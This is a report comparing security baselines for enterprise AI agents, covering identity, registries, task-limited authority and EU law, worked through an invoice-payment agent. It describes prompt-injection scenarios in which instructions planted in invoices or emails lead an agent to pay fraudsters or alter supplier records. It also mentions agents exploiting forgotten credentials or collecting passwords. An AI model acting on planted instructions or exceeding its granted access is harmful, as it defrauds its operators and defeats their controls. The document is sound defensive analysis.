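| ETSI EN 304 223 | – | Only the permissions the system needs | Separate environments for development | Inventory of assets, and logs | Incident and recovery plans |

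Identity and access have the most detailed coverage, perhaps because identity specialists took up agents early and already had protocols to adapt. Stopping an agent has the least detailed coverage. Only Familusi and colleagues treat it as a separate outcome, and the project considers it one of the less developed outcomes.

### Whether agents should do high-impact work

The publications disagree most sharply about what organisations should let agents do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Familusi and colleagues, by contrast, want organisations to "move up the autonomy curve", and the last stage they describe is an agent that changes software while the team is asleep.

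The agencies' other recommendations do not fit neatly with that sentence. They recommend human approval before any high-impact action, and for high-stakes actions they want both a person's approval and agreement among several agents. A company that kept to low-risk tasks would need neither. The agencies begin by noting that agents already work in critical infrastructure and defence, so they may have written these items for organisations that will exceed the limit anyway. In the conclusion they advise starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and favouring containment over efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The limit is most naturally read as temporary, but they offer no test for when the field has matured enough to lift it, so it could last indefinitely.

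The companies mainly argue that banning agents fails. Familusi and colleagues describe a security officer who can either allow agents without proper controls or block them while employees adopt them quietly. Huszcza adds that a company that blocks agents can no longer see them, so it carries the same risk with less information. Neither source gives figures. The argument is strong for coding agents, which a developer can download in minutes. It might also hold for payments, even though the finance department controls the payment system, because a browser agent that works through an employee's own login looks like that employee to the system.

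Familusi and colleagues conclude that the six outcomes let "autonomy scale without risk scaling with it", but the white paper contains no test results showing that the controls work. The agencies doubt that anyone can yet validate agent security reliably. If they are right, a company may satisfy all 35 items on paper without knowing whether its agent is safe enough for high-impact work.

How much this matters depends on the task. A payment system can check whether an invoice agent stays under a limit and pays only approved suppliers, and a tester can verify that check without understanding the model. No such check can reliably establish whether a supplier's email about a new bank account is genuine. An agent that decides this alone relies on its model's judgement, which nobody knows how to validate well. Neither side distinguishes between actions that ordinary software can check and actions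 that depend on interpretation, but the companies' case is much stronger for the first kind.

*Agent Baseline* also can't determine which tasks a company should delegate. Potrec of Keycard, who co-drafted it with Familusi and colleagues, says that it takes the company's intent as given. If a company asks for something vague or unwise, the controls will carry that out faithfully, so setting the right scope remains the company's responsibility. The agencies do address which tasks to delegate, and a company could follow both by using the draft to control agents on low-risk tasks.

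The agencies' guidance and the companies' draft contradict each other on approval. The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out. Item AUT-05 of the draft sends actions above an agent's approved level of autonomy or impact to "a person or deterministic decision point", so fixed software rules can approve them. Agent Baseline's October architecture also allows automatic approval of high-impact actions. Alice's employer could let a rule approve a 50,000-euro payment under the companies' draft, but not under the agencies' guidance.

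An agent that only prepares payments falls somewhere in between. If the payment system reliably refuses approvals from the agent's account, a mistake produces a bad draft that a person can reject, and the task begins to look low-risk. That classification depends on the boundary holding, so the company has to test the boundary first. Even so, the agent reads suppliers' bank details, so the task is hard to call non-sensitive. On a strict reading, the agencies would advise against using an agent for it even if the agent could not move money.

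The agencies' limit is the better default for a company that hasn't tested its boundaries. The agencies have no agent security products to sell, and the limit's main drawback is delay. The companies' draft is more useful once management has decided to go beyond that limit, because its items on stopping and evidence are better organized.

### Other disagreements

The documents also differ in what they try to control. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include advice on training models, structuring prompts and monitoring an agent's internal reasoning. Familusi and colleagues explicitly do not try to control the model's reasoning and instead place their controls outside the model. A company can do both, but if money is short, it should put the external controls in place first.

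The agencies would deny access to every agent missing from the registry. Familusi and colleagues would let a company set a risk threshold and leave agents below it unregistered, provided that those agents can't reach anything valuable. The agencies' rule is simpler to test, but a threshold is more realistic for a large firm where employees try out small agents every week, as long as someone sets it sensibly.

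The baselines agree less about identity than they appear to. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for a short-lived identity that reflects the agent's current code and model. Familusi and colleagues call for a stable identifier for each agent, with a separate record of each run. An agent can have both if the short-lived identity points to the stable one, but a buyer who asks vendors only for "agent identity" could get either.

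### What is binding now

No law yet requires a company like Alice's to follow any of these baselines. The closest thing to a binding requirement is the EU's AI Act, which applies to AI systems in general and has no separate category for agents. Its main security duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal class that depends on what a system is for.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how a system behaves. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which would seem to include prompt injection, although the article doesn't use the term. Both articles are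 technology-independent, much like ETSI's consumer-device baseline.

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an EU amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that select job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

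An agent that matches invoices probably won't be high-risk even then, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary accounts work. The CV-screening system from the National Cyber Security Centre's example almost certainly would be, since the list includes the evaluation of job candidates. This is awkward for agent security because the Act classifies systems by their effect on people's safety and rights. An agent that can only rank CVs is therefore high-risk, while one with access to a company's entire bank balance may not be.

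Some duties already apply whether or not a company uses agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate security for personal data, and invoices usually contain some, such as the name of a contact or a sole trader's bank details. If Alice worked for a bank, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act would also require her employer to manage the risks of its information systems, including the agent. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a cybersecurity duty under the AI Act since August 2025, but it covers only the model and the infrastructure it runs on, so it doesn't limit what a customer's agent can do with a payment system.

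A company can also make a baseline binding by contract. Alice's employer could require its vendor to meet selected items from *Agent Baseline*, and would have a legal claim if the vendor failed to. But without a conformance programme, no accredited assessor can certify that the vendor meets them, so the contract would also have to specify the tests.

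## Identity: which agent acted, and for whom

Several other requirements depend on identity. For example, the payment system at Alice's company can refuse approvals from the invoice agent only if it can distinguish the agent from Alice. The operator must be able to tie every consequential action to a distinct agent, a run and an initiating principal, and must ensure that no agent passes as a person. The initiating principal is the person, service or approved standing purpose that the agent acts for during a run. Alice is the initiating principal for the Tuesday batch of invoices.

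The closest published wording is item AUT-01 of *Agent Baseline*, in which Familusi and colleagues also ask for the deployment, task, target and time of each consequential action. They don't define "consequential", but an accounts department could reasonably include anything that moves money, changes a record or sends data outside the company.

An auditor can easily test attribution by picking a payment from the payment system and asking a colleague to name the agent, the run and the principal from the records alone. Impersonation is harder to rule out. If a tester gives the agent Alice's password, the payment system will probably let the agent in, because a password check doesn't verify who typed it. A code sent to Alice's phone would stop that attempt, but not an agent working in a browser where Alice has already logged in.

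### Definition, instance, run and account

A log entry about "the invoice agent" could refer to four different things.

| | At Alice's company | What a record of it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Version 12 of the invoice agent, with its model, instructions and tools | Whether a faulty instruction affects every office |
| Deployed instance | The copy running on the Dublin office's server | Whether someone tampered with one copy |
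| Run | Alice's Tuesday batch | What the agent had read before it prepared a payment |
| Account | The login that the payment system accepted | Which credential to cancel |

Many systems record only the account. Familusi and colleagues describe a software-patching service in which two developers submit jobs at the same time through one service account. Once a change reaches the company's internal systems, nobody can see which developer asked for it, and a prompt from one developer's files can use access meant for the other's job. Giving the agent its own account wouldn't fix this, because both jobs go through the same agent. The service has to pass on the identity of the developer and the run with each request.

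Records also need to identify each run as well as the agent. If a supplier plants an instruction in one of Tuesday's invoices, the company needs to check what the agent did in that run after reading it, and in later runs if the agent keeps a memory between them. If the records identify only the agent, the company may have to check every payment the agent has ever prepared.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, divides the subject differently, into the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority a person has delegated. Separating the model from the agent is useful because two agents can share a model and behave differently. But the scheme has no separate category for the run, even though one process may handle Alice's batch and then a colleague's.

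The Coalition for Secure AI asks for agents to have both a persistent identity and a short-lived one. The persistent identity can belong to the agent's definition, and each instance can have its own short-lived identity.

### What any implementation must supply

Each agent needs a unique identifier that the company never reuses. Otherwise a two-year-old log entry might point to the wrong agent.

The identifier alone doesn't prove which agent sent a request, since any program can send it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates. Typically, the harness has access to a private key and the registry lists the matching public key. The harness signs each request with the private key, and the payment system checks the signature with the public one. Someone who intercepts the request can't use it to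 sign a different one. The agencies recommend fresh proof of identity before every privileged call. The private key should stay out of the model's input, because a planted instruction could get the model to repeat it.

An API key, the fixed string that many programs present when they call a service, is a poor substitute. It proves only that the caller has a copy, and Fisher points out that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

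Nobody can discipline or sue an agent, so a person has to answer for it. Familusi and colleagues ask for both a business owner and a technical owner. At Alice's company, the head of accounts payable could decide whether the agent's work should continue, and an engineer could repair or stop it. Familusi and colleagues also want business departments to register their own agents under criteria written by the security team, which can't keep track of every agent employees set up.

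When the company retires an agent, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends revoking the agent's identity and tokens, erasing its private keys, dealing with any sensitive data it held, and withdrawing the rights it had passed to other agents. The company should keep the registry record, because an investigator may need it later. A tester can check the retirement by trying to use the old key.

### The registry record

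The table combines the registry fields that Familusi and colleagues and the Coalition specify, with sample entries for the invoice agent.

| Field | Sample entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Agent 0417, version 12 | Links log entries to the right agent and release |
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments | Gives reviewers something to compare its actions with |
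| Owners | Head of accounts payable; finance systems engineer | Shows who decides and who repairs |
| Risk class | High | Determines how strict the controls are |
| Status and decisions | Approved; one exception, which expires in March | Shows whether it may run, and who accepted any exception |
| Runtime identities and keys | Public keys for the Dublin and Lyon instances | Lets other systems check the agent's proof |
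| Components and other agents | Model, mailbox search, attachment reader | Shows which agents a faulty component affects |
| Effective access | Can read purchase orders and prepare payments | Shows what the agent could do if it went wrong |

Effective access is probably the hardest field to keep accurate. If a tool server has its own login to the supplier database, an agent that calls the tool can change supplier records even if the agent's own account has no such permission. Familusi and colleagues ask for the record to include access an agent gets through its components, so someone has to trace each component's credentials as well as the agent's.

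Products on the market can require much less. HashiCorp's *Agent registry* describes the agent records in Vault, a product that stores and issues credentials. Each record must have a name and a link to a Vault identity, but the description and owner are optional. An identity can also exist without an agent record. Vault then treats it as an ordinary program and doesn't apply its rules for agents, so an unregistered agent is less restricted.

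### Refusing unregistered agents and keys

The Five Eyes agencies' rule is that systems refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. The rule has to cover keys because names are easy to copy. An attacker can start a program, call it the invoice agent and generate a key for it, but the payment system will refuse the program's requests because the registry lists a different key. The agencies also want operators to tie each identity to authorised roles and periodically compare the registry with the agents that are running.

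Strict refusal makes every payment depend on the registry. If the registry is unavailable, the payment system has to refuse the agent or rely on a recent copy of the list, which may still include an agent that the company retired that morning. Refusing is usually better for payments, because an invoice can wait an hour.

The rule doesn't stop someone who has stolen a registered key. The agencies warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may miss this impersonator until a clear anomaly appears. The rule also doesn't stop an agent that logs in as Alice, because the login gives the payment system no sign that it should check for an agent's key.

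### NIST's objections to borrowed credentials

Fisher reports that people now commonly give agents their personal and work logins, and calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". The post draws on comments about NIST's concept paper, which received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Fisher objects mainly to the loss of accountability, especially in financial transactions and health records, where organisations need non-repudiation. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster through Alice's login, neither Alice nor the company can prove whether she made the payment.

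Similar problems arise when developers install an agent on their own computer and run it under their own account, as many do. Fisher accepts that this is convenient, but it lets the agent impersonate the developer and use all the developer's access. The company also struggles to keep a central registry of agents on scattered laptops, and fixed credentials accumulate in local files. Fisher expects local agents to remain in use and suggests running them in a hardened harness or a sandbox. Either can limit the damage, but if a sandbox contains the developer's login, the logs still name the developer.

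Agents can also obtain credentials by asking for them. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent request more information from its user during a task, and Fisher warns that an agent could use this to collect a password. The protocol includes a warning against using the feature for sensitive information, but the warning won't stop a user from typing the password.

Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% used shared API keys and the rest let agents inherit people's credentials. This supports the claim in *Agent Baseline* that most agents have no identity of their own. It also suggests that shared keys are more common than borrowed personal logins, although *Agent Baseline* presents borrowed logins as the usual arrangement.

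### Certificates, tokens and attestation

Existing technologies each supply part of the proof. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, issues short-lived certificates to running programs. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, puts a helper program on each machine. When a process requests a certificate, the helper checks details such as the account it runs under and the fingerprint of its software package against those registered for that identity. Another program on the same machine therefore can't get the invoice agent's certificate just by requesting it. But as Otsuka and colleagues put it, SPIFFE "authenticates the container and not the content". The certificate identifies the process but doesn't establish who started the run or what instructions the model is following.

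OAuth can supply the missing principal. In an on-behalf-of exchange, the agent presents its own credential together with Alice's token, and the authorization server issues a new token that names Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. The payment system can then record that the invoice agent acted for Alice. The new token shows that Alice gave the agent some access, but it doesn't prove that she wanted this payment. The exchange also works best over a single step. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every system in a longer chain of agents verify who started it.

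Attestation is cryptographic proof of what software is running and where. In the design that the Coalition for Secure AI describes, the agent runs in a protected area of a processor. The hardware generates a key pair there and produces a signed statement that links the key to a measurement of the code. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential, which a payment system verifies before granting access. This can reveal changes to the agent's code. But an unaltered agent can still follow a planted instruction, and the measurement covers only what runs in the protected area. If a vendor hosts the model elsewhere, the company has proof about its harness but not the model.

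A company can combine these methods. Otsuka and colleagues report that Block, a payments company, uses SPIFFE and OAuth together in production. A company that does this would still have to add a run identifier, because the same certificate or token may be used in more than one run.

### Hard cases

Suppose a vendor replaces the model behind the invoice agent. The agent may behave differently even though its instructions, tools and owners are the same. The survey by Otsuka and colleagues describes a proposal to put a fingerprint of the model into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would catch an attacker who swaps the model while the agent keeps its credentials, but it would also turn every routine update into a new agent with no history. It seems better to keep the identifier, record a new version and suspend the agent's approval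 until someone has tested that version. The Coalition's paper allows for a similar approach, in which a company can require a signed manifest that states which model the agent should use, and block high-impact actions if the loaded model doesn't match.

With a hosted model, the company may see only a product name that stays the same through several updates. Familusi and colleagues ask for limits on what the agent can reach and for "another reliable signal" that the model has changed, but they don't specify the signal. The company could run the same test invoices each morning, but they might not reveal a small change in behaviour.

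The attachment reader is also difficult because each copy may exist for only a few seconds, so nobody can fill in a registry record for every copy by hand. The company can register the reader's definition once and have its platform give each copy an identity when it starts and record its parent agent and run. The Coalition also describes a "crew" pattern in which collaborating agents share a service account. This is convenient but conflicts with the Coalition's own advice to eliminate shared accounts. If a payment has the wrong amount, the company can't tell from a shared identity whether the reader misread the invoice or the main agent changed the figure.

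Separate identities help only if the agents can't read each other's keys, which is hard to ensure when they run in the same process. If the main agent defines a new sub-agent during a run, the company has no reviewed definition to register. It can still record which agent created the sub-agent and with what instructions, and hold the main agent's owner responsible.

When an agent runs at two in the morning and no one is at work, there is no person to name as its principal. Reusing Alice's saved login would make the log falsely show that the agent acted for her. Familusi and colleagues instead attribute such runs to a named purpose with an accountable owner, such as "nightly invoice matching" under the head of accounts payable. The same approach works when a supplier's email starts the run. The supplier triggered the run but has no authority to give the agent, so the principal is still the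 approved purpose. The purpose has to be narrow, because one like "finance automation" is so broad that it would explain almost nothing about a run.

The requirement works worst for a personal agent that shops online with its owner's password. The shop doesn't control the agent, and Fisher says businesses may struggle to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at ways to give agents their own authenticators tied to their users, but this work is at an early stage. Fisher argues that the secure method also has to be the easy one. A shop could offer agents a separate login that takes less effort than sharing a password, but if it then blocks agents that identify themselves, their owners will go back to passwords.

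A company contacted by another organisation's agent has to decide whose claims about that agent to accept. Suppose a supplier's agent asks Alice's company why an invoice is unpaid. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, the supplier can publish an "agent card" that lists the agent's name, address and skills. A signature can show that the holder of a particular key published the card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the contents are self-declared.

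The Coalition for Secure AI offers two ways to handle outside agents. The company can register them in advance, which gives strong guarantees but takes work, or it can check signed, short-lived credentials with each request. Unknown agents should get conservative access, such as read-only permission. The second method doesn't fit the Five Eyes rule on unregistered agents unless the company registers the credentials' issuer instead of each agent. For Alice's company, that seems a reasonable compromise for a question about an invoice, but not for a request to change a supplier's bank account.

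SpruceID, a digital identity vendor, wants every working agent to have a delegation chain that leads back to a responsible legal person. This would help when a supplier's agent causes a loss, but the supplier and its customer would first need a shared way to express and verify the chain. NIST's planned demonstration may not provide one, because it will focus on agents inside a single enterprise, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

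### Gaps in the standards

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and related documents in April 2026 and found that none covered an agent's whole lifecycle. They rated SPIFFE and a related standard as ready for production, but only for identity. They considered OAuth a partial solution and SAML, an older single sign-on standard, unsuitable because it assumes that a person is using a browser.

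They identify five gaps. The most fundamental is intent, since no technology can verify that an agent's reasoning still serves its principal. The second is delegation, because no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised an action taken by the third or fourth agent in a chain. Identities can also be copied, so hundreds of instances could present the same valid credential. The fourth gap is enforcement. When a company blocks agents that lack approved credentials, employees may move them to channels that the company can't monitor. The last is the cost of checking so many identities so often.

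The survey concludes that companies cannot build agent identity by extending systems designed for people, and that engineering alone won't close the gaps. Fisher argues nearly the opposite, that companies should build on existing standards. Fisher has the better case for an agent inside one company, because Alice's employer can identify the agent, its instance, the run and Alice with existing tools, and the survey accepts that OAuth handles a single delegation well. The survey is more convincing about chains of delegation that cross several organisations. Even there, part of what is missing is an agreed format for recording the chain, which sounds like a problem that engineers and standards bodies could solve, although verifying intent is much harder.

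### Whether a known agent did the right thing

In a reply to Fisher's post, David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies said that identity is not authority. A system may identify the calling agent and still be unable to determine whether that agent has authority for a particular action. Prompt injection strengthens this objection. If a planted instruction gets the invoice agent to prepare a payment to a fraudster, every identity check can succeed, because the request does come from the registered agent during Alice's run.

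The objection is correct, and the baselines mostly allow for it. The Coalition deliberately separates who an agent is from what it may do, and OpenAI's guide for enterprises calls for authorization controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. But those controls depend on identifying the agent. Identity also helps after an incident, because the company can find the other payments from the same run and block the agent without locking Alice out of her own account.

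The log will correctly show that the fraudulent payment came from a run on Alice's behalf, but a manager might wrongly conclude that she asked for it. Two industry coalitions have asked NIST for a clear distinction between human intent and agent execution, as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. For the invoice agent, this means recording Alice's request next to the agent's actions. A reviewer could then see that she asked the agent to match Tuesday's invoices, and that the new bank account came from an attachment.

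## Access: authority limited to the task

Once the payment system has established that a request comes from the invoice agent, during a run that Alice started, it still has to decide whether to carry the request out. Most systems look up the account's permissions. A permission allows an account to do something, and it lasts across tasks until someone removes it. Authority is what the agent may do for its current task, and it ends with the task. The agent's account may have permission to prepare payments to any supplier, but if Alice has asked the agent to handle one invoice, it has authority over that invoice only.

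Familusi and colleagues build their access items on this distinction. A company can still assign an agent access to a system, but the assignment becomes "eligibility rather than possession", because the agent has to request each use and each request gets a fresh decision. The vocabulary isn't settled. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, uses "authority" for everything a principal may do and "grant" for the part that goes to an agent for one task.

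Unneeded permissions are a bigger problem for an agent than for ordinary software. An agent plans around the access it can see, and Familusi and colleagues argue that extra access therefore changes what it decides to do. If a payment fails because a supplier's address is out of date, an agent that can edit supplier records may well edit that supplier's record. Fisher adds that an agent may exploit a vulnerability or use forgotten credentials to get more access than its operator intended.

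### Four requirements

The published advice on access comes down to four requirements. The operator must ensure that:

- an agent can do only what its current task needs;
- a check outside the model decides on each consequential action when the agent attempts it;
- the check refuses the action if it cannot verify a fact on which the decision depends;
- no agent receives more authority than the party delegating to it holds.

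An agent should have only the access its task needs, which is the principle of least privilege applied to a task instead of an account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. A tester can check the rule by using the agent's account to attempt something outside the task, such as opening another supplier's invoice.

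However, the access a task needs depends on how the agent carries it out. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to write a report. It can process approved records locally, or it can retrieve a larger dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, even though the task doesn't require the extra access. A system that limits permissions to what the agent's proposed plan needs would therefore grant them all. The agent should first look for an adequate plan that its current permissions allow, and ask for more only if it finds none.

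Requiring a permission decision at each action rules out reusing decisions from start-up, as the agent did in the agencies' customer-support scenario. The agencies want a central service to decide on each request. The Coalition for Secure AI also wants checks at every step between agents and at the final tool or database, because a check at the entry point doesn't cover later steps. The company can test this by lowering the agent's limit halfway through a run and seeing whether the next payment above the new limit fails.

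*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, separates the central service that makes access decisions from the enforcement points, which can be in different systems. The security team can then change a rule once, and the payment system and the supplier database will both apply it.

*Agent Baseline* (item AUT-06) calls for refusing an action when information about identity, policy, context, evidence, approval or the state of the target system is missing. For example, if the supplier database is down, the payment system can't confirm the payee, so it refuses the payment. A tester can check this by disconnecting the database and attempting a payment. The Coalition adds that the company should decide in advance what happens after a refusal, such as handing the work to a person. Without a plan, staff will be tempted to switch the check off during an outage.

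The published versions of the delegation rule differ slightly. The Coalition writes that a delegate's scope "MUST NOT expand" and should narrow at each step. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, requires each step to reduce the scope. Taken literally, that requirement would prevent an agent from handing its whole task to a replacement. Here, attenuation means the weaker rule that authority never grows, which is enough to prevent escalation.

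### The intersection rule

These requirements fit together in one formula. Treat an action as a combination of an operation, a resource, an amount and a time. Let *P* be the set of actions that the initiating principal may take, *C* the agent's ceiling (the actions it may ever take, for anyone), and *T* the actions that the task allows. The agent's effective authority *E* is the intersection, meaning the actions that appear in all three sets:

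*E* = *P* ∩ *C* ∩ *T*

If the agent delegates part of the work to another agent, with its own ceiling *C′* and a smaller task *T′*, the delegate's authority is

*E′* = *E* ∩ *C′* ∩ *T′*

It follows that *E′* ⊆ *E*, which means the delegate may do only what its caller may do. The same holds at every further step, so no agent in the chain can exceed the authority of the run that Alice started.

Suppose Alice's company caps any payment the agent prepares at 5,000 euros. At 10:00 Alice asks the agent to handle one invoice for 1,200 euros and gives it 15 minutes.

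| | Operations | Largest payment | Invoices | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (*P*) | Read, prepare, approve | 50,000 | All in her office | While she has the job |
| Agent's ceiling (*C*) | Read, prepare | 5,000 | All in her office | While the agent is registered |
| Task (*T*) | Read, prepare | 1,200 | Number 8841 | 10:00 to 10:15 |
| Agent's authority (*E*) | Read, prepare | 1,200 | Number 8841 | 10:00 to 10:15 |
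| Attachment reader (*E′*) | Read attachments | None | Number 8841 | 10:00 to 10:15 |

In this case the result is the same as the task's set, but each set matters when something goes wrong. If Alice mistypes the amount as 12,000 euros, the ceiling stops the payment. If a trainee limited to invoices of up to 1,000 euros starts the same task, the payment system refuses because of the trainee's limit, even though the agent's account could prepare the payment. If a planted instruction tells the agent to prepare a payment of 4,800 euros to a different supplier, Alice's limit and the ceiling both allow it, and only the task rules it out.

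The sets can change during a run. If Alice moves to another department at 10:05, *P* no longer includes payments, and a payment request at 10:06 should fail. A system that calculated *E* at 10:00 and stored the result would still allow the request, which is another reason to calculate *E* at each action.

Attenuation complicates the use of the attachment reader, which the company created so that the main agent wouldn't have to open files from strangers. Under the formula, the main agent can delegate the right to read attachments only if it has that right itself. The company can avoid this by having its platform derive the reader's authority directly from Alice's request. The main agent can then ask for the attachment's contents without being able to open the file, and both agents remain within what Alice may do.

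### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for taking the principal's rights into account is in a short paper, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The paper tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, collected usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

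Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was originally correct and became wrong only when Tymshare added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file by name wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and would later hold more.

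The intersection rule, which allows only the rights that the user and the program share, blocks the overwrite because the billing file is in the compiler's set *C* but not in the user's set *P*. But the statistics file isn't in *P* either, so the rule alone would also stop the compiler from writing the statistics it has to record. Hardy warns readers who attempt a solution not to forget the statistics file.

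The rule should apply to each request separately, based on the principal that the request serves. The compiler writes debugging output for the user, but it collects statistics for Tymshare, which would count as an approved standing purpose under the baselines. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly separates an agent's own rights from the rights it exercises on someone's behalf. Tymshare tried a version of this with a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

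An agent's model shouldn't choose which authority to use for an action, because a planted instruction could manipulate that choice. Instead, the harness can run every action the model proposes under Alice's authority, and use the agent's own rights only for fixed chores such as writing the log.

Hardy preferred to replace the arrangement with capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. A Tymshare user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not have passed one for the billing file unless they already had one. Tran and colleagues want something similar for agents. An agent would receive a narrow, revocable set of capabilities for each task, specifying the destination, type of data and purpose, and everything else would be off by default. They leave open how detailed the capabilities should be.

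In the Tymshare case, the operating system could identify the user who had made the request, so it could have checked that user's rights. In a prompt injection, by contrast, a supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice. The payment system then receives a request from Alice's run and checks Alice's rights, which extend to 50,000 euros. The supplier has no rights in the system, but the request doesn't show that the instruction came from the supplier. A company that checks only the user's rights and the agent's will stop the trainee from misusing the agent, but a planted instruction can still make the agent prepare a payment of up to 5,000 euros to anyone. Most of the protection against prompt injection therefore comes from *T*.

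### A payment within every limit

Suppose an attacker intercepts invoice 8841 and replaces the supplier's bank account number with their own. The attack does not need a hidden instruction in the invoice. The agent reads the invoice, finds a matching purchase order and prepares a payment of 1,200 euros to the attacker's account at 10:07. The intersection rule allows the payment because Alice could make it herself, it is under the agent's ceiling, and it is for the right invoice at the right time.

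In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) formally define a successful attack of this kind as one in which the site's access check returns "valid" for an action outside the set the owner intends. They propose two checks in addition to authorization. One applies rules that the owner has signed, and the other uses the target system's own description of what an action changes and whether the change is reversible. Surprisingly, they exclude prompt injection from the attacks their framework is meant to stop, even though their adversary can influence the agent's prompts. Still, an owner's rule requiring review of any unfamiliar bank account would catch the altered invoice, whatever the cause.

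The company can also define the task more carefully. The Coalition's sample rule for an invoice agent requires the supplier to be on an approved list, but the forged invoice names an approved supplier, so the task should specify the account number from the company's supplier records as well. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between a source's evidence for a choice the agent is already allowed to make and its proposal to change what is allowed, which only someone with the authority to do so can approve. The invoice can be evidence of the amount due, but a new account number on it is a proposal that needs this approval.

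There are two ways to enforce this. The payment system can compare the account number with the supplier record and refuse the payment if they differ. Or the company can follow Hardy and not let the agent specify account numbers at all. The payment tool would accept only a reference to a supplier record, so the agent would have no way to request a payment to the attacker. This design is better because it doesn't rely on a check to catch the wrong account number.

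Both methods rely on the supplier record being right. If the agent can edit supplier records, a planted instruction can make it change the record and then request the payment, as in one of the Coalition's failure scenarios. The agent's ceiling should therefore exclude edits to bank details. Access rules for agents will not stop an attacker from persuading a person in accounts to make the change.

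### Limits that apply to the whole task

Attenuation checks each delegate's authority only against its caller's, so it doesn't limit what several delegates do together. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent buy one item. The agent delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. Similarly, invoice 8841 could be paid twice if the main agent gave the job to two payment agents to save time.

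When a limit is cumulative, *T* in the formula has to be a set of permitted histories rather than single actions, so that a payment of 1,200 euros is allowed only if the task hasn't already produced one. The payment system then needs a shared record, where it reserves the amount against the task before preparing a payment. It must check the available amount and reserve it in one indivisible step, because otherwise two agents could both see 1,200 euros available and both use it.

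Timeouts cause a related problem, because if the payment system doesn't respond, the agent can't tell whether it has prepared the payment. Conventional software retries with the same identifier, so the receiving system can detect a duplicate. An agent may instead change its plan, split the payment in two or try another tool, and the new requests won't carry the old identifier. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the reserved amount unavailable until the service confirms what happened. It would also help if the harness attached the invoice number to every payment request, since that number stays the same however the model rephrases its plan.

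### What credentials must satisfy

The agent needs a way to show its authority to the payment system, usually a token. The decision to grant this authority is separate from the token. Familusi and colleagues note that a grant can also be an identity that exists for one run, or a policy decision with no token. Any token the company issues must meet four conditions.

| Condition | Negative test | Technology that can help |
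|---|---|---|
| Short life | Use the token at 10:16 | Tokens that expire with the task |
| Narrow scope | Use it for invoice 8842 | Token exchange, Rich Authorization Requests |
| Use only by the rightful holder | Use a copy on another machine | Sender-constrained tokens |
| Storage outside the model's context | Search the model's input, memory and files for it | A broker that holds credentials |

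A short lifetime limits how long a stolen or forgotten token is useful. The Coalition suggests seconds to minutes for delegated tokens. But an agent can do a lot in 15 minutes, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also recommends limiting the number of operations. A token for invoice 8841, for example, could be valid for only one payment request, even if it had time left before it expired.

Many systems fail to enforce the narrow limits that their policies set. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential that grants general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the credential is genuine and delivers any message to any recipient, although no component has malfunctioned. The survey's condition for avoiding this is that the credentials and checks allow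 only effects that the approved policy also allows. An implementation may be stricter than the policy, though this prevents some useful work.

Token exchange can name both Alice and the agent in one token, and it can also produce a token with fewer permissions. The main agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token for the attachment reader. The server can apply the intersection rule each time, but each request adds a delay. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, let a token describe a specific operation in structured fields. Alice's agent could carry a token for "prepare one payment, invoice 8841, up to 1,200 euros" instead of one for "payments". The payment system has to read and enforce those fields, because they give no protection if it checks only that the token is genuine.

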